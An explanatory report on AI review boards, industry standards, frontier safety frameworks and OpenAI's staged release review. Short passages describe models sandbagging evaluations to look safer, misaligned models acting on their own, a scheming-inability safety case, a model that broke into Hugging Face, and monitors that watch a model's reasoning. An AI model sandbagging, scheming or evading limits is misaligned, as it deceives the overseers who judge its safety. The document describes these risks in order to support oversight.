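# Internal Review Boards and Industry Standards as Safety Checks Inside AI Organisations

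## What are internal review boards and industry standards, and what are they meant to do?

A review board is a standing body that an organisation sets up to examine its own AI systems or projects for risk. Companies that train large AI models have them, as do some hospitals, public agencies and firms that buy their AI from others. An industry standard is a shared measure of good conduct. It can be a published document, an agreement among companies, or whatever most of them do. An organisation that wants to show it handles AI responsibly will usually point to one or both.

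Both ideas came from other fields. Under US rules, a committee called an institutional review board must approve research on human subjects before it begins, and banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The two checks also depend on each other. A board assesses a particular system, using a standard as well as its members' own judgement.

### What accountability requires

Both checks are meant to make an organisation accountable, but that word is vague. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and offers a narrow definition. One party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first party may then face consequences. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely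 providing information. He also argues that transparency is not enough. A company can publish its test results, for example, without anyone in particular having to judge them.

He uses "consequence" broadly, to include fines, vetoes, lost jobs and ruined reputations. The judge does not have to be the one who punishes. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose bad administration, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Many review bodies at AI companies also only advise, but they can still form part of a working chain of accountability as long as someone else will act on their findings.

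When a company reviews itself, the team that built the system usually has a duty to explain it in a report, and the reviewers' judgement may be very competent. Consequences are the weak part, because the reviewers work for the same chief executive as the people they review, and that executive can overrule them, move them to other jobs or close the committee. If the company imposed the duty to explain on itself, it can also remove that duty.

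### The bodies that people confuse

Companies use names such as "ethics board", "safety council" and "advisory group" loosely, so a body's name is a poor guide to what it can do.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it usually does |
|---|---|---|
| External advisory panel | Outsiders whom the company invites | Comments, usually without power to decide |
| Management review committee | Employees and executives | Examines particular systems; recommends or decides |
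| Single responsible executive | One senior manager, often a chief risk officer | Answers for the whole process of managing risk |
| Board committee | Some of the directors who govern the company | Oversees the managers |
| Internal audit | Staff independent of the teams they examine | Checks whether controls work and reports to the directors |

OpenAI has several of these. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Despite its name, the Safety Advisory Group is a management review committee. External input is optional. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European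 rules, OpenAI states only that it "may solicit" input from external experts.

An external advisory panel fails Bovens's test of accountability if the company consults it before a decision but owes it no explanation afterwards. Bovens calls this consultation, and it can still improve the decision.

The case for a single responsible executive is that committees diffuse blame. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes a chief risk officer as the "single point of accountability" for an AI company's risk process. This officer may gain some independence by reporting directly to the board, but is still a manager. Under *The Three Lines Model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, people who set risk policy and limits are part of management, however often they speak to the board.

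Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a specific unit that works independently of management and reports to the directors, not any audit that takes place inside a company. Directors need this unit because most of them work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise. A company can also hire an outside organisation, called an external auditor, to check whether its controls work.

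### The three lines model

Auditors and bank supervisors have a standard way of organising these bodies, called the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, who also manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports any failings to the directors, who oversee all three lines but belong to none of them.

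For an AI company, Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line and the risk and legal teams in the second. A management review committee fits best in the second line while it is questioning other people's work. Once it decides whether to release a model, it has made a management decision that someone else has to audit. Schuett allows that an ethics board could share the third line's duties, but only if it is independent of management.

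The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. The IIA dropped the word "defense" from the name in 2020 and replaced its paper on the model on July 8, 2026. According to The IIA's *Statements of Position*, internal audit remains the independent third line. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the big companies had internal audit departments.

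The popularity of the three lines model is little evidence that it works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. The existing research covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions. Critics add that several layers of checking can create a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others. The model is useful for working out who should do what, but its presence on a company's organisation chart is weak evidence that anyone is doing that work.

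### Frontier safety frameworks and safety cases

Review bodies at the leading AI developers work from two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it tests its most capable models, what protections they need and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI model evaluator METR, lists features that recur across these policies, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and both internal and external oversight.

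A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

### Three meanings of "industry standard"

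A company that claims to follow industry standards may mean any of three things.

A *formal standard* is a published text, usually from a standards body, that sets out what an organisation should do. The two that come up most often are ISO 42001, on managing AI, and ISO 27001, on information security. An accredited body can examine a company against either standard and certify that the company meets it.

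An *agreed practice* is something companies have promised one another, or a government, to do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one example, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. A proposal from one company does not count until others join. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, is one such proposal and offers "a starting point" for shared safety standards.

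*Common practice* is what most companies in the trade actually do, whether or not anyone wrote it down or thought it wise.

All three appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI cites ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. It commits to keeping the document in line with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is closer to an agreed practice, though it is backed by a statute. It also draws on "industry best practices", which it does not define. OpenAI says its approach to safety is "informed by" ISO 42001 and its security programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001, and it lists ISO 27001 certification among its security checks. A company could be "informed by" a standard without meeting any of its requirements, and of these terms only certification means that an outsider has inspected the company.

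The term "best practice" also needs care, because an industry's common practice can fall well short of the best practice elsewhere. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observed that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practices in risk governance. Where that holds, a developer can match all its rivals and still do less than a bank would do routinely.

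### The case for and against self-review

The best argument for internal review is that employees can see failed test runs and unreleased models, and know which results surprised the people who ran the tests. Schuett points out that external auditors may lack context, that companies may be unwilling to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually covers only a single point in time. Access also makes internal review faster. An engineer on a review committee can ask a colleague for another test the same afternoon, while an outside firm first needs a contract and a confidentiality agreement. Internal review can also draw on scarce expertise, since few people understand the most capable models well and many of them work for the companies that build them.

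Physical access does not guarantee that risk staff get all the relevant information, though. Schuett reports the criticism that they may not realise they see only what the people building the AI systems choose to show them.

Internal checks also face a conflict of interest, because the company judging whether a model is safe to release earns money from releasing it. Critics of the three lines model argue that people whose job is to take risks have historically had incentives to put profit first, and that risk staff who work close to them come to share their appetite for risk. Internal auditors are better protected but not immune. Schuett, who favours internal audit at AI developers, concedes that senior management can capture it, that it adds friction, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Hiring outside auditors makes audits less dependent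 on the company but creates a security problem, a trade-off that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats as one of the main questions in setting up such a unit.

Secrecy makes these checks harder to judge from outside. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers have become more open about public releases, but outsiders know far less about how they decide to use a model internally, and some researchers suspect that internal governance of those decisions may be largely absent. Even when a developer publishes a safety argument, its role in the developer's decisions can be unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. After comparing the argument with the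 company's other documents, the outside reviewers could not tell whether it had contributed to the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research.

The two sides of this debate mostly address different questions. Access, speed and expertise affect whether insiders can find a danger, while conflicts of interest and dependence on management affect whether they will report it and whether anyone will act. Supporters of internal review could be right about all of the insiders' advantages, and the review might still never stop a release. Schuett recommends external audit as a complement to internal audit. That seems right, because the people who watch the tests cannot vouch for their own employer, and an outsider who visits once a year cannot replace them.

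### One model, from test results to release

In an invented example, a developer called Calder has a frontier safety framework with a threshold for cyber attacks. A model crosses the threshold if it can break into reasonably well-defended systems without human help. Calder's model, Heron, is still in an isolated research environment when tests suggest that it has crossed the threshold. The research lead, who is in the first line of defence, now has a risk to manage. Industry standards already influence Calder's work. It ran the tests before release partly because other developers' policies call for that, and ISO 27001 bears on how it guards Heron's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a stolen copy.

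Next, Calder's engineers want to use Heron for coding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own tests and monitoring. Calder's management review committee also reviews Heron at this stage. If Calder's framework covered only public releases, the committee might not have to.

Before the public launch, the team writes one report on what Heron can do and another on its safeguards and how well they work, following the pattern in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A more ambitious developer would build both into a safety case. The committee reads that testers got past the safeguards in 4 of 60 attempts. ISO 42001 doesn't help the committee judge whether that is acceptable, because it covers how a company manages AI and gives no figure for tolerable failures. The committee consults the external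 advisory panel, whose members disagree, and then recommends a month's delay. The chief risk officer supports the recommendation, but the chief executive, with a competitor's launch a week away, approves the release.

Only the directors can now impose a consequence. If their committee hears about the disagreement in time, it can press the chief executive to wait, and the full board can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety. If the committee relies on the chief executive's summary, it may never learn about the disagreement. Internal audit should prevent this, because an auditor can read the review committee's minutes and tell the directors what that committee recommended. But Schuett notes that people in other industries often complain that internal audit steps in too late. Calder's auditors read the minutes in March, after Heron had gone on sale in November.

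## Who sits on a review board, and how common are such boards?

In the Calder example, the management review committee could recommend a delay but not order one, and its members worked for the chief executive who overruled them. Calder could have designed the committee differently. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) divide the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Their term "ethics board" covers both committees of employees and outside trusts. They draw on a handful of existing boards and do not test which designs reduce risk, so their paper is most useful as a guide to what a company gives up with each option.

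### The five design choices

A board's lightest responsibility is to advise leaders on strategy, such as which research to pursue, which investors to accept and how fast to commercialise. The board can object before the company has spent much money on a plan, but leaders can ignore the objection, and probably will if the directors care mainly about profit. A board that reviews particular models acts at a more decisive moment, when the company can still prevent an accident or misuse. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, recommends whether a model should go ahead and on what conditions. Reviewing models takes more time and expertise than advising on strategy, and the board will miss some dangers unless it also reviews publications, because people can misuse research findings as well as products.

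Some boards interpret the company's ethical principles. Their rulings can restrain a company whose principles are public and taken seriously by its staff, but if the principles are mainly publicity, the rulings will be too. Other boards concentrate on extreme risks from future systems. The most powerful responsibility is choosing the company's directors, which Anthropic has given to a trust.

The main choice of legal structure is between an internal and an external board. An internal board is a team or committee of employees with insiders' access to information, but senior managers can close it, as Twitter in effect did when it fired several members of its Ethical AI team in 2022. An external board is a separate legal entity, usually with a contract that binds the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts rather than AI models, is an elaborate example. Meta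 funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the board's members.

Schuett and colleagues expect external boards to be more independent and credible than internal ones. One external board could also serve several AI companies and build up expertise across them. But an external board gets information more slowly and understands the company less well, and few companies will want to constrain themselves this way.

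Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can take more cases and include more kinds of expertise, but has more trouble agreeing. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest matters more. Directors are more likely to listen to senior members, which is especially important if the board can only advise, but junior people often do the actual work. Full-time members could follow a complicated risk assessment from start to finish, but they are hard to find because people with the right expertise are scarce and usually have other jobs.

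Boards generally decide by vote. If the quorum or required majority is too high, a board may be unable to adopt some decisions. Deadlock then blocks a launch that needs the board's approval, but allows one that goes ahead unless the board objects. A board that can meet only at the company's request may also be too slow in an emergency.

A contract gives a board only limited power to make the company obey it. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company that broke such a contract would normally owe compensation, but that the board could not force it to comply. Rights under company law are stronger. A company can create a special class of shares that gives a board powers it can enforce, and could in theory write such powers into its charter, although the researchers knew of no company that had done so. A board without legal power can still publish its opinion, and its members can resign in protest.

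A review board needs money, information and outside help. A company that controls the board's yearly budget can use it as leverage, so Meta funded the Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. Information is harder to secure, because a company may withhold facts, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, perhaps unintentionally. Managers' reports might be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative, so the paper recommends checking several sources against each other. It expects internal audit and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. Outside experts can fill gaps in a board's knowledge, but if the company already has an auditor, a board that hires its own may pay a lot to repeat the same work.

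According to the paper, other parts of a company could do everything a board does, and boards mostly support or duplicate existing work. The researchers think the duplication is justified when the stakes are high, but only if the board's members are able and willing to do the job.

### What makes a member independent

A board member is independent to the extent that she can object without losing anything she needs. Working outside the company helps but does not guarantee independence. The business school IMD points out that companies pay most outside members for their time, and asks whether these members will "bite the hand that feeds them".

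The simplest way to control a board is to choose its members. A chief executive who appoints people likely to agree with him has no need to pressure them. A board is harder to steer if it selects its own later members, as the Oversight Board does through a committee. Someone still has to choose the first members, and Schuett and colleagues often favour a special formation committee for this, because a bad first choice can destroy the board.

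Unpaid board members have no income to protect, but few people can do serious work for nothing. The police-technology company Axon paid members of its former panel $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and held two official meetings a year. Most professionals could give up that much. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work, which would be much harder to give up. Paying them through a trust that holds several years' money reduces the danger, because Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off their pay.

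Who can dismiss board members matters as much as who can appoint them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a specific reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that members should not be removed for their substantive decisions. Fixed terms give some protection, but renewable terms give influence to whoever decides on renewal. Oversight Board members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, so up to six more years of service may depend on renewal for a member in her first term.

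By these measures employees are the least independent members, because the same employer appoints and pays them and can promote or dismiss them. Companies can reduce this problem without bringing in outsiders. If the directors decide a reviewer's pay and dismissal, the chief executive cannot punish her without their agreement.

Members also depend on the company in less obvious ways. An outside academic may hope for research funding or a later job, and even a well-paid member with a secure term can judge only what the company shows her. IMD describes companies as torn between publishing a panel's deliberations, which risks embarrassment, and using non-disclosure agreements, which makes the panel look like a token gesture. Such an agreement also weakens a panel that can only advise, because its members' leverage comes mostly from being able to go public.

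### Boards at G42, SAP, Merck, Microsoft and IBM

In February 2025, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced its frontier safety framework and named four of its own officers to a Frontier AI Governance Board (G42, 2025). Andrew Jackson and Adele O'Herlihy held senior posts in responsible AI, Martin Edelman was general counsel, and Alexander Trafton was in charge of technology risk.

The four members covered technology, law and ethics, and a group that small can meet at short notice. But all of them worked for G42. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company, so if Inception had submitted a model for review, he would have been judging his own firm's product. Edelman is also a G42 director, as the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* shows. He gives the reviewers direct access to the other directors, but as a director he may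 also be overseeing decisions he helped to make as a reviewer.

G42 has since reorganised. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025), a Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee has taken over the governance board's duties. A separate review committee examines AI products across the group and can halt a project in extreme cases. Both committees sit below an executive council, which draws its authority from the group's chief executive. G42 describes the review committee as independent. It may well be independent of the teams whose work it examines, but that would not make it independent of the chief executive. When the report was published, the council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little so far.

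Outsiders now have trouble telling whether Jackson and the other three still review G42's most capable models. The October report sets out the committees' duties but does not name their members, and a summary on G42's website still refers to the Frontier AI Governance Board. Jackson had become group chief AI officer by February 2026, according to The National (2026).

The German software company SAP created an external advisory panel of experts from academia, politics and industry to work with a steering committee of its own executives from development, strategy and human resources (SAP, 2018). This is a sensible way around the trade-off between knowledge and independence, since the executives know the products and the outsiders have no career at SAP to protect. The panel is still fairly weak. About five years later, SAP described it as meeting twice a year under the sponsorship of Thomas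 Saueressig, the executive board member for product engineering. He was well placed to act on the panel's advice, but he also ran the part of the company that the advice was likely to inconvenience. Two meetings a year are enough to discuss policy, but not to review individual releases. SAP has kept the arrangement, and E3 Magazine's *SAP's new AI ethics policy* describes an external panel alongside an internal AI Ethics Council.

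IMD reports that leaders at the drug company Merck must explain in writing any decision to reject the digital ethics panel's advice, which makes the panel harder to ignore. In Bovens's terms, this gives leaders a duty to explain that ordinary consultation lacks, although the panel still cannot impose consequences. The Oversight Board's rulings on content bind Meta, so IMD goes too far in ruling out a veto for any panel made up largely of outsiders. But a ruling about one post affects Meta far less than a ban on releasing a flagship model would, so the precedent may not apply to model releases.

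Microsoft gives much of the work to individual managers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Microsoft's framework makes designated senior executives responsible for managing risk and subjects the policy to independent internal audit. It also mentions a chief responsible AI officer without clearly defining the job. In 2023, Microsoft also had a committee called AETHER (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) that advised the company's leaders. It had five working groups, on subjects including fairness, reliability and safety, and engineering practice. The committee regularly invited engineers to these groups, which gave it a source of information besides managers' reports.

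IMD counts IBM among the companies that have adopted some form of digital ethics board. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has summarised its AI governance practices but has not published a safety framework for severe risks. This makes IBM harder to compare with the others.

### How many frontier developers describe such bodies

The best count of review bodies at frontier developers also comes from Stelling and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frontier safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not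 mention the practice, 50% if it addresses the practice moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments generally score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher made the first pass on governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, and Cohere came last with 7%.

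The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 90% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 70%, their averages would be 45% and 35%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%. The ceiling for governance was 75%, almost four times the median and the highest of the four areas, while the ceiling for risk analysis was only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. If so, most developers could fix their governance sooner than their risk analysis.

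The details show which bodies are missing.

| What the framework describes | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75% (six companies) | 10 of 12 scored at least 50% |
| A management committee dedicated to risk | 90% (G42) | Median 0% |
| A committee that advises management | 90% (OpenAI) | Next best 25% (Meta and Naver) |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 of 12 scored 0% |
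| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 of 12 scored 0% |
| A board committee overseeing risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 9 of 12 scored 10% or less |

Most companies described how they would decide whether to release a model, but few described anyone with the job of challenging that decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored 50%, but its auditors might check only whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the procedure controlled the risk. Companies scored somewhat higher on external audit. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews limited to procedure.

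The median of 0% for management risk committees means that few frameworks describe a committee of managers responsible for decisions about risk, not that few companies have any committee at all. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is a management review committee, but Stelling and colleagues credited it as an advisory one, so it did not count towards the stricter category, in which only G42 scored above 25%.

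### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, not their conduct. They acknowledge that a company with good private practices but a vague framework gets a low score, while one that promises a lot and does little gets a high one. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests and limits. The study also did not judge quality, so a committee of poorly informed members could score as well as a good one.

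A framework can leave out review boards that already exist. In 2023, Google DeepMind had its Responsibility and Safety Council and Microsoft had AETHER, but neither company received any credit for a management risk committee. If those two bodies and OpenAI's advisory group count as review boards, the number of the 12 companies known to have had one rises from one to at least four. The total could be higher, since other companies may have boards they do not describe.

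Low scores for documentation can still point to a real weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on company surveys and other evidence as well as frameworks, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. A council may meet regularly without outsiders knowing whether it has that power.

G42's strong result also calls for caution because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then scored it, as disclosed in the study. Some of the agreement between the framework and the criteria may reflect shared ideas about what a framework should contain. The 90% score for a management risk committee is easy to defend because the framework set up a committee and listed the posts on it. The framework also scored 90% for external audit, although it only promised one.

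The sample also leaves out companies that published no framework. METR listed six of these that had made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the commitments. Including these companies would probably lower the median. Some do have safety staff. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had more than ten technical employees, though the institute found no clear governance structure there.

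Several of the scores are now out of date because companies have rewritten their frameworks:

- Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then, up to 3.4.
- Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.
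- Meta issued a new document in the same month, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

OpenAI and xAI had not revised their main frameworks by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. OpenAI added a second document in May, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The index does not cover the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver or NVIDIA, so their scores may also be out of date, and G42's committees have certainly changed.

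The revisions changed some of the governance, but the index suggests that large gaps remain. Meta's new document names posts that the old one did not, including a director of alignment and risk who receives employees' reports of non-compliance. Even so, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Anthropic's new policy requires at least one external reviewer for risk reports that cover highly capable models and contain significant redactions. Anthropic's own leaders and overseers judge whether the redactions are significant, so they help decide when external review is required.

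European rules may make the documents more specific. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must assign and document responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A company could meet this duty by naming individuals, committees or both, so better documentation would not necessarily mean more boards.

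### Ordinary companies, hospitals and public agencies

The 12 frameworks cannot be used to estimate how many hospitals, public agencies or ordinary companies have a review board, because they come from frontier developers writing about extreme risks from their own models. A hospital is more likely to be deciding whether to buy another organisation's diagnostic tool, and it might give that decision to an existing patient safety committee instead of creating an AI board.

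Definitions would matter even more in a survey of such organisations than they did among the developers. Asked whether they have an AI ethics body, SAP and G42 could both truthfully answer yes, SAP because of a panel that meets twice a year and G42 because of a committee with the power to halt projects. A useful survey would ask who sits on the body, how often it meets, whether it examines particular systems and whether its decisions are binding.

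The US government has told federal agencies to convene AI governance boards, so a high count among them would mainly show that they had followed this instruction. An agency can comply by putting senior officials on a committee that coordinates policy but never examines individual systems.

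## How does an AI system pass through review, and who can stop it?

OpenAI's review process is a useful example because its written procedure specifies who recommends, who decides and who can reverse a decision. Two state attorneys general have also documented some of those powers. Most of the procedure is in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, so it matters whether that document still applies.

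### Is OpenAI's 2025 framework still in force?

OpenAI's existing safety framework still appears to be in force, although the company plans to change it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, because the framework no longer fit the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the old framework to rate its Astra model "Critical" for cyber attacks, a level none of its earlier models had reached. In November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the framework by late November.

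The delay matters because the 2025 version has no safeguards ready for a model this capable. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company improvised its protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and tighter network access. OpenAI could reply that it only had to specify safeguards, and that it did so in its posts about Astra. That may satisfy the framework's wording, but a standard constrains a company much more if the company wrote it before it had a valuable model waiting.

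### What starts a review

Under the framework, a review begins when OpenAI plans a deployment that has a "plausible chance" of crossing a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the risk. This applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to an AI agent that is a big step up in capability, even if only employees will use it. It can also apply to an old model if OpenAI makes it available in a new way, such as by letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

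The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to such harm. The invented threshold at Calder, where a model could break into reasonably well-defended systems without human help, is close to OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

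Other risks do not trigger this review. OpenAI handles political persuasion through its rules on product use and model behaviour, and treats help with nuclear weapons as a subject for further research. A model can therefore pass the review and still cause harm that the reviewers were not required to consider.

The trigger also depends on a guess about a model that nobody has fully tested. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any review that starts only when staff expect danger has the same weakness.

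### What evidence the reviewers get

The advisory group first receives a Capabilities Report. OpenAI runs each covered model through automated tests and decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its most powerful settings, their best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use it.

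The group can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies, experts' attempts to misuse the model or an assessment by outsiders. The group considers how reliable the automated tests were as well as their scores. Some discretion is sensible because a test can be badly designed, but it also means that a worrying score does not automatically lead to action.

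Models can also distort the evidence by sandbagging, which means doing worse in a test than they would in real use. This makes them look safer than they are. OpenAI responds by either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

If the model crosses a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The team preparing it lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to specific safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work. It also estimates the remaining risk and notes any limits to its information. OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. For malicious users, the team might claim that monitoring will catch misuse before it becomes serious, and cite the share of attacks that monitors caught in trials. For a misaligned model, it might claim that the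 model cannot reach the systems it would need to cause harm, and have testers try to break through the barriers.

The team sets a passing mark for each safeguard, but the framework has no general limit on the number of failures. Calder's committee would still have had to decide whether 4 successful attacks in 60 were acceptable.

A good Safeguards Report comes close to a safety case, and OpenAI wants to require this kind of argument earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

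Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to, and OpenAI promises outside testing only where it judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Reviewers who judge this evidence well may still not notice that a test was never run.

### Who recommends and who decides

After reading the reports, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes, such as better safeguards or a more limited release. Under the framework, these proposals should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group also considers the risk that rivals' models already pose.

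OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. They also appoint its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. So the chair could decide the group's recommendation even if most members disagree.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leaders can decide without the group's participation, because the framework does not allow it to "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its advice. The group will normally be heard, since it reviews every deployment the framework covers.

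It is reasonable to let the chief executive decide alone, because a chief executive who does so cannot blame a committee, and because an advisory group that could block a decision by doing nothing might be dangerous in an emergency. But this also leaves the decision with the person responsible for the company's commercial success.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore risks having colleagues find out. That risk is modest, because employees must first know there is something to ask about.

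The framework gives the advisory group no formal appeal. Employees can report suspected violations through the company's policy for raising concerns. The directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But there is no waiting period before a launch to give the directors time to do this. If they act after the launch, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

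Review continues after release. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it has to check the evidence and reconsider whether the safeguards are sufficient. The advisory group can fast-track urgent cases. For major deployments, the company publishes the scope of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact this information.

### From research to staff use to release

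In November 2026 OpenAI described a process with more stages. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment and another before the public can use it. A fuller account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what changes at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
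|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and their tasks | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation |

The first review comes before a large increase in risk, because a model that misbehaves during staff use can directly affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around safety or security limits. OpenAI also replays records of its staff's programming work to see how the new model would behave in the same situations, and checks whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, which is easier if the model writes out its intentions as it reasons.

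Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts that the model set off during staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. The stages both restrict access and produce evidence. A month of staff use creates a record that no laboratory test could supply, though it means employees take some of the risk first.

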